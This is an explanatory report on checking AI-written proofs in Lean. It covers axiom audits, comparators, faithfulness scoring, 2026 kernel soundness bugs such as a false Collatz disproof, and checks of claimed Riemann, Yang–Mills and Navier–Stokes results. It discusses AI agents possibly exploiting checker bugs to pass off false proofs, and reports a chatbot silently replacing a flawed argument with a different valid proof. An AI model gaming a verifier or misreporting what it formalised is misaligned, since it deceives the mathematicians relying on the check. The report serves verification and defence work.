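A project can compile and still leave its main theorem unproved. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which presents a tool for matching papers with Lean code, points out that the theorem may depend on a `sorry` through a chain of earlier results. Lean's `#print axioms` command follows such chains and lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one Lean uses for `sorry`. An unfamiliar axiom on the list may be a sign of cheating, but it may also stand for a published result that would be too hard to formalise. Even so, Rute warns that every extra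 axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between honest and malicious code. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, and the marks that Lean displays next to a finished theorem are enough for everyday work. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The guide puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in this category as a precaution, without claiming that AI systems usually cheat. Because code can also change the environment in which the user reads the results, the guide recommends a comparator for anything that may be malicious.

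A comparator takes a challenge file, in which a person has written the formal statement, and a separate solution file containing the AI's proof. It processes the solution in a sandbox, exports it, and tests whether it proves the theorem stated in the challenge file. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists the conditions under which the result is guaranteed. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because doing so could have altered the challenge file. The solution must not exploit a hole in the sandbox. The Lean kernel must be correct, but if the user also runs an independent kernel called nanoda, only one of the two needs to be correct.

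Even then, the comparator shows only that the proof matches the challenge file. Whoever wrote that file may have misstated the theorem, so a person still has to answer the first of Buzzard's questions.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) shows what a thorough check looks like. AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem used in a famous result on quantum computing. The team then

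1. ran 228 tests for unproved steps and 68 tests for non-standard axioms across selected parts of the code, and found that the main theorem depended only on the three standard ones;
2. used a comparator to confirm that the theorem matched a separately written statement;
3. audited that statement, together with one of the original paper's authors, by following every definition down to Lean's most basic concepts.

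The third step was the only one aimed at fit, and it took people who knew the mathematics.

The last of the four questions concerns the kernel itself. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Developers quickly fixed the bug. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and one command can run them all on the same proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

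Agreement between kernels does not show that people have described a theorem correctly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the latest release of Lean. The new release also changed the list of axioms for eight theorems without changing what the theorems meant. Anyone who repeats an audit therefore needs to know which version of Lean the original auditor used.

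### OpenAI's October release

The 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 address 372 open problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

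Sources disagree about how much of the release had Lean code. OpenAI's figure, in the notes accompanying the release, was roughly 42% of the "top-line results", according to *Studying proof data with proof theory*. Leech and colleagues also give 42%, and describe these as complete Lean certificates. In November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and he counted 290 theorems with code. Neither percentage of the 722 papers matches 290 exactly, since 42% is about 303 and 45% is about 325. If OpenAI's figure refers to the 372 problems instead, it comes to about 156.

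Some disagreement between the counts is to be expected, because OpenAI was still adding code, one problem may have several papers, and a paper can have some Lean code without a complete Lean proof. It seems safe to say that between 40% and 45% of the papers had some Lean code.

Fewer had a formal proof of their main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main result, as Buzzard reports in the Xena Project post. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself but which is not the conjecture. This statement is in a folder of comparator challenges, so a proof could pass the comparator without settling the conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the code for a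 paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, has the same shortcoming.

OpenAI never claimed that these 38 formalisations covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of them were finished. Readers can still be misled if they assume that Lean has checked the headline result of any paper that comes with Lean code. Without the 38, about 252 formalisations remain, which would be 35% of the papers if each belongs to a different paper.

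The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error all lacked Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction on which the other two depended. This is weak evidence that formalisation protected the other papers, because there was only one error and well over half of the papers had no Lean code. The error would most likely have been in one of those even if formalisation made no difference. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the formalised results.

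Outsiders had not finished checking the release by mid-November. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard noted that in many cases people still had not systematically asked his four questions, though he had no reason to expect the results to fail.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines ten OpenAI results from August, reports that OpenAI once considered a proof attempt likely to be correct but reassessed it after experts criticized it. A preprint described in *Studying proof data with proof theory* compares OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean code. One step in the written argument requires an estimate that uses four additional derivatives, but the formal result it cites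 uses five. A mismatch like this does not invalidate the theorem that Lean checked, but Lean has not certified that step of the paper, so a mathematician who reuses the written argument may be relying on something unproved.

### Measuring whether a translation is faithful

People cannot audit hundreds of papers quickly, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison between text and code. Some methods compare a new formal statement with a reference version already known to be right, but these are of limited use for new research, where a trusted formal version rarely exists. Other methods test whether the expected consequences follow from the new statement.

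Another approach is to have an AI model compare the two versions. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research papers into Lean, has the model match each clause of the English theorem to part of the Lean statement. The model then checks the Lean statement for anything missing from the English, such as an added assumption or a fixed value where the text means every value. The audit instructions for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* also suggest testing the definitions on special cases. That would expose the Fermat error at once, since setting every number except the exponent to 0 is an obvious case to try.

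Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, turn the comparison into a score between 0 and 1. A model judges how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions (*P*), how well it preserves the conclusion (*C*), and how faithful it is overall (*H*), which includes whether any implication points the wrong way. The score is

√(*P* × *C*) × *H*.

If the translation keeps one of two assumptions and preserves the conclusion, *P* is 0.5 and *C* is 1. With an overall judgement of 0.9, the score is about 0.64. If the conclusion is completely different, the score is 0, however accurate the assumptions are. When a score is too low, the system revises the Lean statement and tries again. It counts a Lean proof as evidence only if the statement is faithful enough.

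FaithSieve uses these scores to find the first error in proofs written in ordinary language. It has to divide each proof into small steps, because Lean might otherwise prove a true conclusion by a different route and miss a mistake in the written proof. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a Lean proof that *a* implies *c* does not show that either step is valid.

The researchers tested FaithSieve on two sets of problems for which experts had verified the first error in each invalid proof. They counted a result as correct only if the system accepted a valid proof or identified the exact step where an invalid one first went wrong.

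| Test set | GPT-5.4 judging directly | FaithSieve | FaithSieve's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 olympiad problems | 72.29% | 81.43% | 18.57% |
| 200 university problems | 75.0% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

The gains are substantial, but the system still gave the wrong answer for about one proof in six. Because these figures measure the whole system, they do not show how often the faithfulness score is wrong or how much of the improvement came from dividing the proofs into smaller steps. A high score is also only a proxy for an expert's reading of the statement, and because a model assigns it, it has the weaknesses of any model judge.

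*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) has the person who wrote the proof compare it with the formal version. The system translates a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and then translates the Lean version back into ordinary language, shown next to the original steps. Verified claims get a green mark, and unverified ones get a yellow mark with an explanation. Students can therefore see how the system interpreted their proof without having to learn Lean. The system must also not silently repair a faulty argument, because a valid Lean proof of the right theorem would then hide the student's mistake.

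Guo and colleagues studied LeanSide with 23 participants alongside its use in a course. They examined how students respond to the feedback, so the study gives no error rate for translating research theorems. The method is also limited because AI models translate in both directions. If a model misreads a step and then describes its Lean version in the student's original words, the back-translation will look right.

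### Whether a checked proof is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that accepting a result is still basically an appeal to authority, even if it passes all four tests. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he does not consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

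Friedman bases this on how mathematicians learn. He borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to imagine a third crossing will fail and come to see why the claim is true. A certificate confirms the claim without providing that experience. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a person who raises objections and needs to be convinced.

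One reply is that Lean differs from most authorities because anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the check, using kernels that other people wrote. Mathematicians also routinely rely on each other, using published theorems without working through every proof. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. By that standard, a test that does not depend on a reader's patience or reputation is an advantage.

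The two positions are largely compatible, since Friedman cares mainly about understanding and Hales about reliability. Both concerns apply to the formal statement, which someone has to understand before the result can be relied on. A mathematician can read the nine lines for the zeta function result and decide personally whether they express the right theorem. But few people could check the 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, so nearly everyone would have to trust whoever did.

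## Errors in the proof checker itself

Buzzard's last question is whether a proof exploits a bug in the kernel. For a long time this was mostly a theoretical concern. Breitner writes that for many years people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and that summer a fake solution to a famous problem relied on one.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

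The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda. The error that let it through was unrelated to the conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept a proof of any statement.

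Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, lists every earlier version of Lean as affected. The false proof used no axioms, so Lean's list of axioms would not have revealed the problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the bug worked even against a comparator.

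The bug was in how the kernel handled *inductive types*, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. A family tree, for example, could be a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because the type being defined appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could use an invalid expression as that parameter and derive a contradiction from it.

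Code normally goes through Lean's front end, which would have caught the invalid expression. The false proof avoided the front end by using a *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but De Moura calls this misguided. He argues that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

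Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component of a structured object, such as the first number of a pair, nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type. The false proof put an expression with a wrong type name in that parameter. It needed both bugs to pass both checkers, because nanoda would have rejected other kinds of invalid expression there, and Lean's kernel would have rejected this one almost anywhere else.

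Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the bug had recently become available.

### The bug hunt that followed

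Another kernel bug came to light a few days before the disproof. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found six more programming mistakes. Later searches with OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove `False`. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem covering the whole search for bugs.

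Only some of the mistakes were *soundness bugs*, faults that let a checker accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of Selsam's first six as soundness bugs and one more as a possible one. Hulin's find, the Collatz bug and the three in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) bring the total to eight confirmed soundness bugs between late July and mid-September.

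| Release with the fix | What went wrong | Did nanoda reject the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A definition could contain a variable that nothing defined | Not reported |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped unused parameters in nested types (the Collatz case) | Only once its own bug was fixed |
| 10 August | A fault in the system that divides Lean code into modules | Yes |
| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise some types as possible propositions | Yes |
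| 10 August | Authors could choose names that clashed with the kernel's internal names | Yes |
| 14 September | The result of an equality test could depend on earlier tests | Yes |
| 14 September | A test for propositions answered "no" to a term it should have rejected | No |
| 14 September | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | Unaffected, since nanoda does not run on Lean's runtime |

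The equality bug was subtle. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition was sound but not complete, so it could confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c* but fail to confirm that *a* equals *c*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated all members of a group as equal. Whether it accepted *a* = *c* therefore depended on what it had compared before, and a specially built input could use that inconsistency to prove `False`. The kernel now stores each compared pair separately. In December, theHigherGeometer (2026) tentatively reported that the latest development version of Lean has an equality test without the underlying gap.

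The release notes for these fixes list no published theorem that relied on one of the bugs. A mathematician writing ordinary Lean code also seems very unlikely to trigger them, because the Collatz bug and Selsam's first six finds could be reached only through metaprograms, and the last three required deliberately constructed input. Anyone who doubts an older result can recheck its proof on a repaired kernel.

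A greater worry is that an AI system might exploit a bug because that is easier than finding the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted, only publicity stunts that made an agent look devious. De Moura expects more exploits. Openwall (2026), which hosts security notices, quotes his comment on the Collatz bug: "This is going to keep happening." Breitner's observation is compatible with this view, since agents may be able to exploit bugs without having done so unprompted. People who check proofs from strangers have to plan for such exploits, because a person can always ask an agent to exploit a bug.

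### Does a second checker help?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the case undermined the usual reason for having independent checkers. Lean keeps fully detailed proofs for such checkers, which takes a great deal of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that had got past a kernel, and nanoda had just missed one. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only for the spare to fail when the first car breaks down.

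Paulson's alternative dates back about half a century to the computer scientist Robin Milner. The proof assistant's programming language lets only a small kernel create theorems, by applying basic rules of logic. The rest of the software has to use those rules, so the system does not need to store the proofs.

Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle derives inductive types and recursive functions from a few axioms, using code outside the kernel. This is laborious, but an error in that code cannot create a contradiction because the kernel still checks every step. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, where an error can make a contradiction provable. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with fewer such bugs, to people who care most about soundness.

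De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the Collatz case. The false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, so he thinks a second checker still makes an attack harder if users keep both programs up to date. He also sees an advantage in being able to check a complete proof in a separate process, without having to trust the software that produced it.

The later bugs mostly support de Moura on this point. Developers fixed six after the Collatz case, and running nanoda as well would have protected users against five of them, because it rejected the false proofs for four and was immune to the memory fault. The sixth, a faulty proposition test, supports Paulson, because nanoda also accepted its false proof, apparently through the same mistake. But the four rejections came from deliberate searches for faults in the kernel, so they do not show that nanoda would have been the first to reveal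 the problem in normal use.

Paulson has a good case on the size of the kernel, since at least two of the eight bugs were in the code for nested inductive types. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the doubts about the theory behind these types, but he agrees that the complicated bookkeeping made programming errors more likely. He has since built a tool that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. Lean can therefore derive inductive types in much the way Paulson recommends, although its official kernel still handles them directly.

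### How much protection independence gives

Suppose a false proof has a 1% chance of passing the official kernel and a 1% chance of passing a second one. If the two events are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A third independent kernel of the same quality would reduce this to 1 in a million.

Now suppose that the kernels share some faults. Let *p* be the chance that a false proof passes the official kernel, *s* the share of those passes that are due to a fault the second kernel also has, and *q* the second kernel's chance of accepting the proof in the remaining cases. The chance that the proof passes both is

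*p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

With *p* and *q* at 1% and *s* at 10%, the result is 0.00109, or about 1 in 900, which is eleven times the risk with independent kernels. Adding a third kernel with the same shared faults reduces the risk only to about 1 in 1,000. More such kernels cannot reduce it below that, because a proof that exploits a shared fault passes them all.

Mario Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean, for example, separately from the official kernel, but its treatment of inductive types is a translation of the kernel's code into another language, so it inherited the Collatz bug. For false proofs that use this bug, *s* is 100%, and running lean4lean as well leaves the 1% chance unchanged. An up-to-date nanoda rejects such proofs. The situation is probably reversed for the faulty proposition test, which nanoda missed but lean4lean is thought not to share. Running both is therefore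 worthwhile, though just counting the checkers would overstate the protection.

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also treats a false proof as a random event, but an attacker can look for two bugs and design a proof that exploits both. Updating checkers promptly therefore matters more against an attacker than the calculation suggests, because each fix can break a combination of bugs that an attack relies on. Lean's developers have added the Collatz exploit to the tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares independent checkers. Breitner counted 36 of these checkers in December.

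### Checkers that come with a proof

One way to depend less on luck is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. On 30 July Breitner began with a more modest idea, a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. He then turned to con-leche, a checker with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and de Moura announced in October that Lean would include con-leche.

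The proof establishes that con-leche is *consistent*, meaning that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A model translates Lean's types into sets and their members into elements of those sets. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be an element of the empty set. Since the empty set has no elements, con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, even from a skilled attacker.

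A checker that rejected everything would also be consistent, so the theorem does not show that con-leche is useful. As evidence of its usefulness, de Moura points to its performance on Mathlib. It checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The successful check is also good evidence that none of the summer's bugs had let a false theorem into Mathlib.

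The guarantee assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). A contradiction in the set theory would remove the guarantee, but it would also be a major event for mathematics well beyond Lean.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the result doesn't rely on con-leche certifying itself. It would be circular if con-leche were the only program to check the proof, since a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own consistency. A faulty con-leche could still have been certified, but only if its proof contained an error that the official kernel missed. That is possible, but the known bugs all needed deliberate exploitation. The official kernel also has to be right about only this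 one fixed proof, not every proof that a stranger might submit to con-leche, and people can recheck that proof with other kernels and after every repair.

Trying to prove a proof checker correct also tends to expose faults. Carneiro has been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura notes that finishing the part on inductive types would have revealed the Collatz bug. Breitner mentioned rumours in December that AI had completed the theory behind that project, but nobody had published the result.

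The proof about con-leche covers its source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, supported by a *runtime*, the software that manages memory and other basic operations. The compiled version or the runtime could contain errors. The counter overflow was a runtime fault, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory it could be used to prove `False`. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, which made Lean display its usual marks of approval next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

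To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Sharing an algorithm would normally give the two programs similar faults, but this algorithm has a consistency proof, so the main remaining risk comes from the compilers and runtimes. Those differ between the two programs, so an error in one is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the other. Con-leche and con-ron still depend on the same set theory and the same consistency proof, so running both does not protect against a mistake in the theory or the proof.

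Large projects are now difficult to check with several kernels. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current method, which exports a whole project for outside checkers, does not scale that far. His team is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would let outside checkers process only the parts of a project that have changed.

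## Three AI proofs and how they were checked

Three of the largest mathematical claims of 2026 came with Lean proofs. Mathlib already contained the right formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders could certify the result within a day even though nobody could read the proof. For quantum Yang–Mills theory, experts first had to work out what the formal theorem should state. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof together for the Navier–Stokes equations, and the two differed.

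### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, the number of primes up to *x* stays within roughly √*x* of a known estimate, or within about a million when *x* is a trillion.

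On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files and no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and they are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Because there was no written argument to read, the case for believing this claim rested almost entirely on the Lean check.

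Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It is the statement that if `riemannZeta s = 0`, and the complex number `s` is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then `s.re = 1 / 2`, meaning that the real part of `s` is one half. Excluding 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Because Alpöge's main theorem used this definition, people could tell what he had proved without auditing new definitions.

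Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the checks in the table on the day of the release. The last two rows come from the Lean and Mathlib communities and from Rubinstein.

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Compile every file | No errors |
| 20 November | List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| 20 November, about 18:17 | Recheck every file with the official kernel | All accepted |
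| 20 November, 19:05 | Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted |
| 20 November, 21:19 | Check the exported proof with con-leche, and compare the theorems with separately exported statements | Accepted; all five match |
| 20 November, about 21:55 | Recheck every file with lean4lean | All accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| 21 November, by 13:55 | Check the exported proof with the official kernel and con-ron; run the comparator | Accepted; the main theorem matches Mathlib's definition |
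| 26 November | Run the comparator and six kernels on a much shorter version of the proof | Accepted by all six |

When Sutherland updated his page on the evening of 20 November, three checks were still running: the comparator, the ordinary official kernel, and a version of that kernel with extra protection against memory faults. The communities' joint statement the next day gave the results of the first two. It does not mention the third, but that kernel was one of the six that accepted the shorter proof. None of the checkers rejected either proof.

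Some of them gave no verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the current release of Lean did not support one kind of inductive type in the proof, which was a failure of completeness, not soundness. Sutherland therefore used a newer version of con-leche.

By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the project and obtained the same export file, which the later checks used. If their files had differed, a kernel's result for one would have shown nothing about the others. The export contains no executable code, so anything malicious in the original files could not interfere with the kernels.

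The release also covers *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that give each term in the sum a weight. As Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, the weight depends on the remainder when the term's number is divided by some fixed number. Dividing by 4, for example, gives

1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …

The zeros of this function determine how the primes are split between those with remainder 1 and those with remainder 3. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the corresponding claim about the zeros of all such functions. Mathematicians sometimes use the name for a claim about much larger families of functions, but Alpöge's release covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

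The same kernels checked the generalised result, but fewer people had vetted its formal statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statement about the zeta function came from Mathlib, while three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release. In two of these, a strict inequality excludes actual zeros on the line with real part 0. Without it, the statements would be false and Alpöge could not have proved them, so readers need to check instead that no condition excludes zeros the hypothesis is supposed to cover. Rubinstein explains, in an account of his own checks, why the statements express the intended claims. Naru News reported that, as of 26 November, the Lean communities had certified only the original Riemann hypothesis.

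None of these checks measures how much of the work Claude did. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine account that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a specialist and an AI model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

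In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists calculate with it using well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown that the full quantum theory satisfies a precise set of mathematical axioms. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, explains that mathematicians call this the problem of whether the theory exists, and that it is the first part of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. The second part, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

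In late October OpenAI announced a proof of existence for pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles. Before publishing the proof, it approached the Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross, who formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous, and Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years.

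The committee spent most of its effort comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking whether the Lean proof agreed with the informal account. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that these checks were still under way. They hoped to finish very soon and to release the Lean proof the following week.

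In their fourth statement, dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory.

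For example, mathematical physicists have axioms that any acceptable quantum theory should satisfy, and they had already constructed theories that satisfy them, including the simpler theory of a free field, whose particles never affect each other. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies the axioms would therefore be true, and Lean would accept its proof, but the theory might be the free field. A theorem about Yang–Mills theory also has to connect the theory to the equations of 1954. OpenAI's theorem was presumably much closer to the target than this example, since the committee called it only a bit too weak.

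The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, which the fourth statement does not describe, and the submission passed them. Tests written by the committee are useful because a company that writes both the theorem and its proof can choose, perhaps without noticing, a theorem that its construction happens to satisfy. If the construction stayed the same while the committee wrote the tests, OpenAI could not have tailored it to them.

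Mathlib's definition gave the Riemann proof the same kind of protection, because other people had written it before Alpöge had a proof. Yang–Mills theory had no such definition. 4 gravitons recalls the field as a "zoo" of competing assumptions and objections, where a solution might convince one person and leave another unsatisfied. The blogger had expected AI to take longer on the problem, because part of solving it was convincing people that a particular approach worked.

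The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. No proof checker could have found this, but it affects how impressive the result is, because completing a construction that others had largely worked out is a smaller achievement than inventing it. 4 gravitons reports that Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been working on the same problem with AI tools, and that OpenAI's rough timeline puts its result before the two posted their unfinished work.

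#### Whether to publish before checking

The committee annoyed many people by withholding the proof while reviewing it. Douglas and colleagues reply that OpenAI brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and that they thought they had a responsibility to check it before distributing it. The weak first theorem reinforced their view. They now favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof appears together with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compare this to the preprint server arXiv, where moderators hold submissions for a few days.

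The Riemann case partly supports the critics. Because Alpöge published everything at once, dozens of people could work on it, and the Lean communities had an answer within a day. Immediate publication would not have worked as well for Yang–Mills theory, where the slow part needed specialists rather than computers. But specialists outside the committee might have found the weakness in the first theorem sooner if they had been able to read it.

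Douglas and colleagues concede that there are good arguments on both sides and that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. They propose an open discussion in the physics community, preferably organised by a professional society. Until that happens, they will not delay further releases.

On 25 November they therefore published all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they already knew of. The committee's acceptance of the first proof does not extend to the rest. The committee's work goes well beyond pure Yang–Mills theory. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the physics institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, also mentions quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and the Standard Model of particle physics.

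### Navier–Stokes blow-up

Another Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In September OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid initially at rest can blow up when a smooth external force acts on it.

The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would resolve it. OpenAI's result establishes versions C and D, which allow an outside force. The company does not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that an unreleased model reached the result in 88 hours by coordinating up to 10,000 AI agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean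 version.

OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They conclude that the Lean check does not certify the written proof. They do not dispute that the theorem is correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

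#### How a wrong argument can acquire a correct Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The claim is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The first factor is a square, and the second is not negative when *x* is at least −1.

They gave ChatGPT-6 a proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. This factorisation is wrong because when *x* is 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. They asked for a Lean version of this argument that would compile. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation.

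Such repairs happen because an AI system starts with a trusted formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the statement. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code still follows the written reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text.

#### Four derivatives or five

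The mismatch between four derivatives and five, mentioned earlier, concerns a function *F* on a torus, which is like a square whose opposite edges are joined. The operation *N* gives a function's rate of change in a fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ reverses *N*. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F* using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs the first *m* + 5.

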